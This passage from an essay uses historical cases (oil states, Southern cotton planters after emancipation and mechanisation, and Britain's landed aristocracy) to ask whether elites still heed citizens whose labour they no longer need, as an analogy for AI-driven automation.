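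Torvik (2018), in *Formal Institutions and Development in Low-Income Countries*, concludes that neither side has convincing evidence, because each tends to measure resource wealth in a way that favours its own answer. Oil exports are a large share of GDP in any oil-exporting country that produces little else, so using that share as the measure makes poor and badly governed countries look rich in oil. Oil production per head instead makes rich democracies look richer in oil, because they invest more in extracting it.

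In 2001 Ross thought that both oil and other minerals hindered democracy, but *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) finds robust evidence only for petroleum, which he argues makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. This narrower claim seems reasonable for the years since the late 1970s. It is much harder to show that oil has turned democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross say that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

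### Whether good institutions prevent the harm

Oil seems to have made Norway richer and Nigeria poorer, and Torvik doubts that averaging the two would be very informative. It may be more useful to ask why the effects differed. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Torvik proposed an answer in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), though they were explaining economic growth, not democracy.

In their model, each of N entrepreneurs chooses between running a business and grabbing a share of the country's resource revenue, R, through corruption, political connections or force. A business owner earns a profit of π and also receives λ units of resource revenue for every unit that a grabber receives. λ is 1 where courts and officials treat everyone alike, so that grabbing brings no advantage, and close to 0 where connections decide everything.

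Suppose that everybody runs a business. Each owner then receives π + R/N, and someone who gave up business for grabbing would receive about R/(λN). Nobody has a reason to switch as long as

λ ≥ R / (R + Nπ)

In a country with 100 entrepreneurs, a profit of 9 for each business and resource revenue of 100, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so even fairly poor institutions are good enough. If an oil discovery raises the revenue to 900, the threshold rises to 0.5. In a country where λ is 0.3, entrepreneurs had no reason to grab before the discovery, but now some of them will do better by grabbing. As they leave business, the remaining firms lose customers and profits, which tempts more entrepreneurs to leave. In this model, the country can end up poorer than it would have been without the extra oil.

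Mehlum, Moene and Torvik compared growth across countries between 1965 and 1990, using an interaction term to let the effect of natural resources vary with the quality of a country's institutions. Resources were associated with slower growth where institutions were weak, but the association shrank as institutions improved and disappeared in the countries with the best ones. Their index of institutional quality included the rule of law, corruption and the risk that a government would seize property, but not whether citizens could vote a government out. The ratings also came from the 1980s, so years of oil production could already have improved or damaged the institutions being rated.

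Norway had democratic institutions long before it found oil. Its constitution dates from 1814, parliament gained control over the government in 1884, and all men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913. When drillers found the Ekofisk field in 1969, the country already had competitive elections, strong trade unions and officials who were used to taxing nearly every household. In 1972 parliament set up a state oil company and a separate directorate to regulate the industry, so the company selling the oil did not check its own figures.

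Nigeria began exporting oil in 1958, two years before it became independent from Britain. Its regional leaders soon quarrelled over the census, which decided how many seats each region had, and over the federal election of 1964. Soldiers took power in January 1966. The following year the south-east, which held much of the oil, tried to secede, starting a civil war that lasted until 1970. When the world oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, the extra revenue went to a military government with no parliament to question it. Soldiers ruled for most of the next 25 years.

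Norway was also richer and more equal than Nigeria, and no colonial power had recently drawn its borders, so its older institutions may not be the only reason it did better. Botswana, by contrast, was very poor at independence in 1966, yet it has held regular elections ever since. In 1995 its mineral exports were worth 35% of GDP, the highest share in Ross's list of countries that relied on minerals other than fuel. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, groups it with Norway among the successes that a theory of the resource curse must explain. Nigeria returned to elections in 1999, and in 2015 a sitting president lost and left office even though the government still depended on oil.

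Menaldo later argued that researchers had the order of events wrong. In *The institutions curse theory* (2016) and the rest of its book, he treats oil production as a choice governments make rather than a result of geology. A ruler who cannot collect taxes and may not be in office for long has a strong reason to attract drillers with generous terms. Weak institutions would then cause both dictatorship and reliance on oil, so the two would appear together even if oil did no harm.

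This is a serious objection to any study that compares countries by how much oil they export. It explains less well why oil states and other countries diverged around 1980, since no single weak government caused the price rises of the 1970s. But it makes Norway less surprising, because a government that already taxed everyone could develop its oil on its own terms.

A country does not necessarily need to build a strong state before it can safely have democracy. In *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues studied more than 180 countries and found that which came first made little difference to later growth. They suggest that voters can restrain bad rulers where the bureaucracy cannot. The study concerns growth in general, not oil, but it is a reason to count elections among the protections that Norway had, along with its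 courts and tax offices.

### Smaller studies that isolate the effect of money

Comparing countries may never settle what effect revenue that citizens do not pay has, because no two countries differ only in their revenue. Researchers can sometimes find places within a single country that are alike in everything but revenue.

Brazil's federal government allocates money to municipalities by population band, so a town of 10,189 people can receive noticeably more than a town of 10,188. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo and colleagues compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, which should be alike except for the extra money. The towns with more money had more corruption, as measured by federal auditors, and the mayor's challengers were less educated. Sitting mayors were also more likely to win re-election.

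Brollo and colleagues attribute this to voters not knowing how much a mayor's budget has grown, which lets him provide the same services as before and steal the increase without disappointing anyone. The prospect of stealing also attracts worse candidates. These mayors all faced competitive elections, so unearned revenue weakened accountability even where citizens kept the vote.

The Brazilian study does not show whether the towns' residents would have watched their mayors more closely if the money had been their own. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested this directly in an Indonesian district. She randomly assigned people to think about the district's budget either as their own taxes or as a windfall from elsewhere. Those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the district's leaders. She also gave some people information about government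 spending, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Perhaps people care about the misuse of a windfall but have less reason to look for it.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid the tax before. The provincial government sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, more people went to public meetings with officials or submitted written assessments of the government's performance than in the others, though doing so took time and money. Most owners there still did not pay, so a serious attempt to collect the tax may have been enough to make people take an interest.

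Attending a meeting is a much smaller step than removing a government, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether the provinces or districts became better run. But they support the first step of rentier-state theory, that where money comes from affects how closely people watch the government that spends it. Waterbury doubted this step, and Ross's own figures supported it only weakly. The studies also suggest that publishing what a government receives and spends could be a partial remedy, even if its citizens pay for none of it.

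### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most oil states had little democracy before they had oil revenue. Nearly all the Middle Eastern producers were already authoritarian, and the revenue helped their rulers stay in power. The AI argument concerns countries where citizens can already dismiss their governments, and in those countries oil has had no effect on average. The effect can still be large in individual cases, and in Venezuela it changed over time. Oil revenue sustained the country's elected governments through the 1960s and 1970s, while soldiers took over much of South America. After 1999, under Hugo Chávez and his successor, it helped pay for the dismantling of that democracy.

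Norway and Britain are also limited grounds for reassurance because oil extraction, though it employs few people, did not make anyone else's job unnecessary. Norwegians kept working as teachers, welders and nurses, and they kept paying high taxes, partly because the state saved much of its oil income in a fund. The government gained oil revenue but still needed taxes. Norway is therefore evidence that good institutions can withstand a windfall, but it leaves open whether they would survive most people losing their economic usefulness.

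The small Gulf monarchies depend on their citizens' work and taxes about as little as any states in the world. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, while many citizens hold secure government jobs and pay no income tax. The rulers give citizens free schooling and health care but very little say in government. Kuwait's citizens had more say through an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers, until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

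This is roughly the comfortable but powerless life that some writers expect after automation. The comparison is imperfect, since the Gulf's citizens never had much power to lose, and a few hundred thousand people who share one of the world's largest gas fields are cheap to keep content. Even there, the state depends on human workers, though they are foreigners it can deport. AI systems would be even easier to control, provided that they did what their owners wanted. If machines also ran the oilfields, there would be no workers to stop exports, as Iranian oil workers did under the shah in 1978.

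Ownership is another difference. In most oil states, the government owns the oil in the ground, while AI revenue would go first to private companies and their shareholders. That looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, when companies took most of the profits and Andersen and Ross found no harm to democratisation. But those companies were mostly foreign, and a local politician could win votes by promising to take their assets. AI companies in the United States are domestic, have American shareholders and employees, and can take part in the country's politics. At this stage, economic capture by these companies would be a greater danger than a government rich enough to ignore everyone.

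Dunning's more hopeful argument is that oil can make the rich more willing to accept democracy, because it pays for schools and pensions that they would otherwise have to fund. This would not apply to AI either, because the profits would already belong to the rich, and voters who wanted a share would have to tax them.

Governments might also struggle to tax the profits. Von Knebel's comparison with an oil field is plausible for the buildings and chips, but Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that technology companies already transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and book their profits there. A country that used a great deal of AI but had no AI companies of its own could lose its income from wage taxes and gain no revenue to replace it. It would then have unemployment and a government that was poor as well as less dependent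 on its people.

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on each sale of AI services to final consumers, payable in the country where people use the service. They want governments to introduce it before losing their incentive to look after citizens. The surcharge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, and it would help countries that only import AI. But it might do little to make citizens watch their governments, because the company would pay it and most customers would never see it. The collectors in Kananga, by contrast, went to people's doors and asked them for money. Billing citizens directly might do more to keep them questioning their government, if they still had incomes from which to pay.

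## Planters in the American South, from emancipation to the cotton picker

Oil allowed some rulers to do without their citizens' work, but for most of their history the cotton planters of the American South could not grow their crop without large numbers of Black workers. They used slavery, and later the law, to keep those workers cheap. They lost their enslaved workforce in 1865, and after the Second World War they bought machines that ended their need for field hands. These two changes let us examine whether an elite treats people better when it needs them.

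### How planters kept control after emancipation

Just before the Civil War, about half of the South's wealth consisted of enslaved people, though only 21% of white Southern households owned any. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) cites an estimate of their total value at $2.7 billion, more than half of a year's GDP. Emancipation eliminated this wealth, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, white households' wealth fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

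But the planters kept their land. In 1865 politicians seriously discussed confiscating large estates and dividing them among freed families, but by 1866 the chance had passed. Most freed people therefore had to work for a landowner, often a former slaveholder.

Freed people still had some bargaining power. Planters wanted labourers to work in supervised gangs, as they had under slavery. Freed people refused to sign contracts on those terms, and planters eventually divided much of their land into small plots, which families farmed for a share of the crop. The historian Jonathan Wiener called this system, sharecropping, a major concession. In the five main cotton states, the proportion of land in farms of 500 acres or more fell from a third to 11% within ten years.

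Planters also tried to make it harder for people to withhold their work. Vagrancy laws let sheriffs arrest people who had no job, and anti-enticement laws punished employers who hired away each other's workers. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorised Black workers and voters. Crop-lien laws gave the landowner first claim on a tenant's harvest to cover rent and any food and seed supplied on credit. A family whose share did not cover the debt began the next year owing money and could not easily leave.

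These methods did not fully restore planters' control. Workers moved often, and Ager and colleagues argue that planters had to pay them more than it had cost to keep slaves. Planters used these methods because they needed labour. In the earlier inequality, a greater need for labour raises D, because planters lose more when workers refuse to cooperate. This is why they conceded sharecropping. It can also raise C, because workers who are free to leave, educated and able to vote are more expensive to employ. This is why planters supported vagrancy laws.

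### The recovery of slaveholding families

Ager and colleagues used census records to compare white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those that had owned 18 or more people had about 20% less wealth in 1870 than those that had owned one. According to the version of the study published in 2021, the sons of larger slaveholders had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up by 1940.

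Marriage may have helped slaveholders' sons recover. They tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections could bring credit or a place in a business. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the mill owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Experience of running plantations probably doesn't explain the sons' recovery, because they also recovered in towns and in counties that grew little cotton.

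The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. This could hide large differences in wealth between two farmers in the same county. The planter families' recovery was also relative to other white Southerners. They had kept their place at the top, but the whole region had become much poorer than the North, and about a quarter of that loss was still visible among the sons in 1900.

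### Taking away the vote

For a few years, freed people had formal power too. Congress gave Black men the vote across most of the former Confederacy in 1867, while the army still occupied it, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. By 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black. The new governments taxed property to build public school systems, in some places from nothing.

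By 1877, the Democratic party, which wealthy white Southerners controlled, had regained power in every Southern state through violence and fraud. But Black men kept voting in large numbers. During the 1880s, Republicans and independents won between a third and half of the vote for governor, and federal prosecutors still brought cases against people who rigged elections. In 1890, Congress failed to pass a bill for closer federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 it repealed the earlier enforcement laws. Southern states could then restrict the vote with little fear of federal intervention.

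*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) describes how poll taxes and literacy tests kept people from voting. A poll tax was never more than $2, but sharecroppers had little cash, often had to pay six to nine months before the election, and in some states owed the tax for every previous year as well. Literacy tests usually required people to read part of a constitution before they could register, and the local registrar decided who had passed.

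Naidu measured the effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes but different voting laws. He found that each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8% to 22%, depending on the election. The number of teachers per Black child fell by 10% to 23%, with no significant change for white children. The value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5%, even though some Black workers left. He calculated from these results that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%.

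The income figures are less certain than those for turnout and schools. When Naidu used all Southern counties instead of border pairs, the increase in land values was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The income figures also depend on a simple model of the labour market.

Historians have disagreed about whether the laws mattered much. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that they mostly confirmed an exclusion that white Southerners had already achieved by other means. Naidu's comparison is good evidence against this, because turnout fell on one side of a state border when the law changed there, and armed intimidation would not have stopped at the border.

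Black schools lost teachers but did not close, partly because planters needed workers. The economic historian Robert Margo found that Black families moved in search of better schools, so counties had to provide some education to keep their workers. In 1910, North Carolina's school superintendent warned that talk of withdrawing what little schooling remained would drive the best Black workers out of the state. Black workers therefore still had some bargaining power after losing the vote, but not enough to protect the gains they had made when they could vote.

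### Why formal power was not enough

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson explain this kind of reversal with a model of how an elite buys back the power it has formally lost. In the simplest version, the elite gets its way when

φS > η + ω

S is the total the elite spends on actual power, and φ is how much power each dollar buys. η is the advantage democracy gives citizens, and ω covers everything unpredictable, such as how well citizens organise. The elite keeps spending until another dollar would no longer improve its chances of winning enough to be worth it. When citizens gain the vote, η rises from zero, but the prize for winning stays the same. The elite therefore spends η/φ more, which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage, and wins just as often as before.

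Citizens find it harder to respond in the same way, for the same reason they find it hard to organise revolts. A planter with a thousand acres had a lot to gain from helping to keep wages low, while a sharecropper who gave a dollar to a political campaign would hardly notice the difference it made.

In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson use the South to illustrate how economic institutions can outlast political ones. Slavery ended and the constitution changed, but low-wage plantation farming continued under governments that favoured landowners. Their term "captured democracy" fits the 1880s reasonably well, but by 1910 the South was hardly a democracy for its Black citizens.

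The elite does not always fully offset the vote. It will spend less if the prize shrinks, and its money will buy less power if, say, federal marshals arrest the armed men it hires. If η is large enough, the elite may give up the contest. In the South, cotton machines reduced the prize after the Second World War, and in the 1960s federal enforcement reduced φ and raised η. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

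### Planters and the welfare state

The planters also had influence in Washington. Southern Democrats rarely faced serious opposition, so they stayed in Congress for decades and rose by seniority to lead important committees. *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (Alston and Ferrie, 1999) describes these legislators as the landowners' political agents.

Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the United-States South*, argue that planters and their workers had an unwritten contract. Cotton needed a great deal of labour, and it was expensive to supervise people scattered over hundreds of acres or to replace those who left. Planters therefore offered loyal workers things that wages could not easily buy, such as credit, help with a doctor's bill and, most importantly, protection from violence. Workers gave faithful service in return. The protection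 was valuable because Black workers had no effective civil rights, so planters had a reason to keep them from gaining those rights.

A federal pension or relief payment would have given workers some of the same security without making them depend on the planter. Southern legislators resisted such programmes in the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers and domestic servants, which meant it excluded most Black workers in the South. Planters' influence may not fully explain this, since Treasury officials also wanted the exclusion, expecting the taxes to be hard to collect.

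Alston and Ferrie argue that the resistance weakened once machines could pick the cotton, because planters no longer had to buy their workers' loyalty. In 1964, committees dominated by Southerners approved the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, two of President Johnson's main anti-poverty laws. Planters may have benefited from federal welfare, since it relieved them of any obligation to support old or unemployed workers. Much of the money went to Northern cities, which gave people another reason to leave once the planters no longer needed them.

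A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a think tank, objects to this argument on the grounds that Southern congressmen stopped defending some parts of the system before cotton pickers were in wide use. The reviewer finds the account of the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to tenants, set up cooperatives and sought fairer contracts, more convincing. Planters protested more as the agency expanded. The evidence that planters fought programmes that threatened their hold over tenants is therefore better than the evidence that mechanisation made them stop. By 1964, Southern congressmen were also under pressure from the civil rights movement and from Northern Democrats.

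### Machines replace the pickers

In some places, workers left before the machines arrived. When the Mississippi River flooded in 1927, leading planters in Greenville, Mississippi, stopped steamboats from evacuating Black refugees because they feared losing their workers. National Guardsmen kept thousands of people in camps on the levee.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar, nearby counties that had stayed dry. The Black population of the flooded counties fell immediately and stayed lower. Landowners there later modernised and invested more in capital than landowners in the dry counties. They had tried to stop people from leaving, which suggests that they preferred cheap labour to machinery while they could get it. By holding wages down, repression may have delayed the adoption of machines that would have reduced planters' need for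 workers.

The cotton picker ended planters' dependence on hand pickers. In October 1944, a crowd gathered at the Hopson plantation in Mississippi to watch eight machines pick a field. By the owner's calculation, each did the work of about 50 people. By the end of the 1960s, machines picked nearly all of the South's cotton.

Repression was slow to ease as the machines spread, which suggests that planters had reasons for it besides keeping Black Southerners in the fields. The proportion of Black adults registered to vote in the South rose only from 29.1% to 29.4% between 1960 and 1962, according to *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South* (Wright, 2020). A campaign then registered about 700,000 people in two and a half years, but made little progress in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi.

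Machines also reduced planters' need for labor, so they now lost little by evicting even a good worker in retaliation. In August 1962, Fannie Lou Hamer tried to register to vote in Mississippi, and the owner of the plantation where she had worked for 18 years evicted her the same day. That winter, officials in Leflore County stopped handing out federal surplus food to thousands of poor families after a registration drive began there. Segregationists elsewhere were giving Black families one-way bus tickets to the North, 35 years after planters had held refugees on the levee to stop them from leaving.

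The planters' need for labour had been only one motive for repression. White officials still wanted to win elections, property owners still disliked paying for Black schools, and many white Southerners wanted segregation for its own sake.

### The Voting Rights Act and state spending

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned literacy tests in most of the South and let the federal government send examiners to register voters. By the end of 1967, the examiners had registered more than 150,000 Black Southerners. Local registrars had registered more than twice as many, knowing that examiners might replace them if they refused.

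*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) used the Voting Rights Act's ban on literacy tests to study how Black voting affected state spending. Seven Southern states had literacy tests until 1965, and four did not. Within each group, the study compared counties with many Black residents to counties with few, before and after the Act. If new Black voters influenced state governments, spending should have shifted most towards heavily Black counties in the seven states where the tests had just ended.

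For every ten percentage points of Black population, a county in those states gained an additional 5% in state money per head over the next 15 years. The average county gained 12.4%, and Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives a later estimate by Cascio and Washington of 16.4%. Nearly three-quarters of this kind of state money went to education, and a larger share of Black teenagers enrolled in school in the same areas. The results held after Cascio and Washington controlled for child poverty, school desegregation and local activism.

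White politicians made most of these decisions, since the South had no Black governors and few Black state legislators. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. At his inauguration in 1971 he said that the state belonged to both Black and white people, and he began courting Black voters.

These gains came as planters' demand for Black farm labour was collapsing, which is evidence against the premise that formal rights are worth little to people whose work is no longer needed. But Black Southerners were still useful to the rest of the economy. Many now lived in towns, textile mills were starting to hire them in large numbers, and civil rights campaigners had used boycotts to pressure shops and bus companies.

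Later events suggest that jobs affected how much the vote could achieve. Wright describes how a coalition of Black voters and white moderates kept the Democrats competitive in most Southern states until the 1990s. He argues that trade agreements then helped destroy many manufacturing jobs, which weakened the coalition's common interests. The Republican governments that followed gave less support to public schools and treated the poor more harshly. Wright accepts that this political shift had many causes, but if he is right about the jobs, Black citizens could achieve less with their votes even though they kept the right to vote.

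### Whether federal power and Northern jobs did the work

Black Southerners won these rights with federal help. They first voted under the protection of federal troops, and lost the vote after the federal government stopped enforcing their right to it. Even after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, officials in Mississippi and elsewhere merged districts and abolished elected offices to keep Black candidates from winning. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled that such changes needed federal approval in places covered by the Act's special rules. The Court ended most of that supervision in 2013, when it struck down the formula for deciding which places were covered.

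Federal power was necessary, but it does not by itself explain the change in state spending. The four states without literacy tests were subject to the same Congress and civil rights laws, and their residents could also move north for work. Yet spending shifted less towards heavily Black counties there than in the states with tests. The difference is hard to explain unless the new voters had some influence of their own.

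Northern jobs probably did more to help Black Southerners get the vote than to shape how they used it. About six million Black Southerners left the region between 1910 and 1970. *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South* (Collins 2020) credits this migration with far-reaching political and economic effects. Someone who could not vote in Mississippi could vote in Chicago or Detroit, and presidential candidates needed to win Illinois and Michigan. Northern employers' need for workers therefore helped create a group of voters who could press Congress to protect their relatives in the South. Like pensioners with working children, Black Southerners may have owed some of their formal power to the economic usefulness of others, in this case relatives who had moved north.

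Owners of AI would lack the planters' motive for keeping people poor and tied to the land, though they might still resist voters who wanted to tax them. But planters had mechanised only one crop in one region, and the national government did not depend on them and could overrule them. If AI replaced most workers throughout the economy, those workers could not move to places where employers still needed them. If AI's owners also controlled the national government, no higher authority could make that government respect the vote.

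## Britain's landed aristocracy after industrialisation

In 1800 Britain's great landowners dominated both houses of Parliament, so unlike the Southern planters, they had no government above them. They also owned most of the land, which was still the main form of capital. By the middle of the twentieth century they no longer ruled the country, though nobody had defeated them in a war or confiscated their estates.

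### From enclosure to the land sales

Landowners used Parliament to change who could use the land. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, most of them between 1750 and 1830. The acts turned about a fifth of England from open fields and commons into private plots. Labourers who had kept a cow or a few sheep on the common came to depend almost entirely on wages.

Machines then cut those wages. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines. The unrest spread across the south and east, where rioters burned haystacks and farmers received threatening letters signed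 with the invented name "Captain Swing". Soldiers eventually suppressed the riots. Judges passed 252 death sentences, and the government carried out 19 of them.

At the time, no more than 3% of the English population could vote. Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no members of Parliament (MPs), while landowners chose the members for boroughs that had almost no inhabitants. In November 1830 the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main factions, formed a government under Earl Grey. He proposed to move seats from these "rotten boroughs" to the towns and counties and to give the vote to more property holders. The House of Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. Grey then called an election and won a solid majority, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. After protests in the industrial towns in May 1832, the king promised to create enough new lords to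 pass it, and its opponents gave way.

The Great Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the English population. Landowners kept much of their influence, partly because many of the new county voters were their tenants and had to vote in public until 1872.

Their next defeat was over the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high by restricting imports. The Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, repealed them in 1846 with the opposition's help, although about two-thirds of his party's MPs voted against him. For nearly thirty years repeal did landowners little harm. Then railways and steamships brought in cheap grain from the American prairies, and the price of wheat fell from about 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the early 1870s to less than 23 in 1894. Farm rents fell by roughly a quarter. Germany and France protected their farmers with new tariffs, but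 no British government was willing to make bread more expensive for an increasingly urban electorate.

Meanwhile the electorate kept growing. The 1867 reform gave the vote to many urban workers, and the 1884 reform extended similar terms to the countryside, letting many farm labourers vote for the first time. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30.

Governments answerable to these voters began to tax inherited wealth more heavily. A Liberal government introduced an estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. In 1909 David Lloyd George proposed to raise it to 15% and to tax increases in land values. The Lords rejected his budget, and the Liberals fought two elections over it. They passed the Parliament Act in 1911, which ended the Lords' power to block tax and spending bills and let them delay most other bills for only two years. The king had again agreed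 to create new lords if necessary to pass it. The top rate of estate duty reached 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

Landowners sold many estates after the First World War, though historians disagree about how many. F. M. L. Thompson estimated that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that the amount was much smaller. The share of farmland in England and Wales owned by the farmers who worked it rose from about a tenth in 1914 to more than a third in 1927, although some of these owner-farmers may have been landlords who had taken over farms from their tenants.

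The aristocracy's decline was therefore very slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Lord Salisbury, whose ancestor had been Elizabeth I's chief minister, governed as prime minister from the House of Lords until 1902.

### Whether the elite feared a revolt

The 1832 reform allows an unusually direct test of the theory that elites extend the vote because they fear revolution. The Swing riots peaked between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the results of the two elections.

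Each additional riot in a constituency raised the share of its seats won by reformers by an estimated 0.47 percentage points, after controlling for earlier results there. The number of riots was unrelated to the results of the 1830 election, which suggests that riots were not simply more common in places that already favoured reform. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks, the Kent village from which the riots spread by road. This distance helps to predict how many riots a constituency saw, but should have had little other influence on the vote once links to London are taken into account.

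The size of the effect is less certain. Reformers won 42.9% of seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. On the most cautious estimate, the riots alone would have raised their share to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods produced estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

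MPs seem to have been less afraid of the rural riots than voters were. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined the vote of March 1831, which reform survived by one vote. They found that violence in the towns had some influence on MPs, but they could detect none from riots in the countryside. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than either. This makes sense, because most MPs did not live in the places they represented, and a burning haystack was less alarming to an MP in London than to a farmer who could see it. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier study by Aidt and Franck, suggests that the threat of revolution may have won over reluctant Whigs, while the anti-reform Tories responded differently.

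There is also good evidence that machines helped cause the riots. Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers and farming surveys for threshing machines in more than 9,000 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% of those where they did not. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had been no more violent before the machines spread.

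Each recorded threshing machine was associated with about 0.4 additional riots in the simple comparison and more than six in the comparison based on soil. The higher figure is hard to take literally because the records missed most machines, so one recorded machine may represent several. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in the newspaper advertisements.

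The study also found that machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones. Workers near the towns who lost their winter wages could look for other jobs. Machines had a stronger effect where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers with nothing else to live on.

The rioters gained very little from the 1832 reform and did not get the vote until 1884. Grey told the Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow", and he offered the vote to respectable property holders who might otherwise have sided with the poor. This only partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Fear of revolt probably helped pass the Act, but the elite gave the vote to people it wanted as allies and used soldiers against the rioters.

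### Whether employers needed educated workers

Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that factory owners came to support public schooling because it made them richer, and that fear of revolution gets too much credit for Europe's nineteenth-century reforms. A more advanced machine earns more for its owner if the person running it can read instructions and do arithmetic. Most working families could not borrow money to pay for school, and teaching many people a little adds more useful skill than teaching a few people a great deal. Owners could therefore gain from paying taxes to educate everyone.

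Early factories had little need for educated workers. In 1841 only 4.9% of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required literacy. Demand for skills grew in the following decades. Britain had won most of the prizes at the exhibition of 1851, but at the Paris Exhibition of 1867 it led in only 10 of the 90 classes of manufactures. The proportion of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870.

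Von Knebel objects that a single factory owner would have gained little from schools, and factory owners recognised this themselves. James Kitson, who owned an ironworks in Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in 1867 or 1868 that any manufacturer who founded schools would do so for the benefit of others. Industrialists therefore asked the government to act.

The statistical evidence comes from votes on the Education Act of 1902, which created a national school system and gave public support to secondary schools. MPs were more likely to vote for it if they represented counties whose industries relied more on skilled workers. The theory predicts this because owners of such industries would gain more from schools than landowners would.

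The vote is weaker evidence about whose interests the MPs were serving. By 1902 most men could vote, and skilled workers may have wanted secondary schools for their children. Galor and Moav reject the idea that newly powerful workers forced school reform on unwilling employers, but counties with willing employers could also have had eager parents. The Act also caused a bitter religious dispute, because it made Nonconformists pay local taxes to support Anglican schools. Employers' need for skills was therefore at most one of several influences on the vote.

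The theory also explains schooling better than it explains the vote. Employers who need literate workers have a reason to build schools, but no obvious reason to give those workers the vote.

### Whether part of the elite gained from reform

Another explanation, which Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered in 2004, is that many members of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would change how politicians won votes. As in the selectorate theory, politicians who need more supporters offer public goods, such as clean water, instead of private favours.

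Suppose a government has 100 units to spend. It can divide them among its supporters or build a sewer worth 1.5 units to every resident. If there are 100 voters, a politician can offer 51 of them nearly two units each and defeat a rival who promises the sewer. The other 49 get nothing, so the average voter receives one unit. If the country extends the vote to 1,000 people, the same money provides only about 0.2 units for each member of a bare majority, and the sewer wins. The original 100 voters now receive 1.5 units each instead of an average of one, so they gain from sharing the vote even if nobody has threatened them.

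Victorian cities spent heavily on badly needed water and sewers, but mostly decades after 1832, so this spending can't easily show what reformers wanted at the time. The theory also assumes that the new voters would not use their majority to tax the old ones. That was a fairly safe assumption in 1832, when new voters had to own or rent valuable property, but much less safe by 1909.

There is more direct evidence that self-interest divided the elite. Aidt and Franck found that MPs were more likely to support the bill in the 1831 vote if their constituencies were in counties that would gain seats. The Whigs also expected the new middle-class voters to support them. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed if any one of three things had been missing, namely this kind of self-interest, peaceful campaigning or urban violence. Each could be necessary because the bill passed by only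 one vote.

Similar divisions appeared in 1846, when manufacturers wanted free trade and most landowners did not. A united elite would have been much harder to defeat on either occasion.

### Why owning the land was not enough

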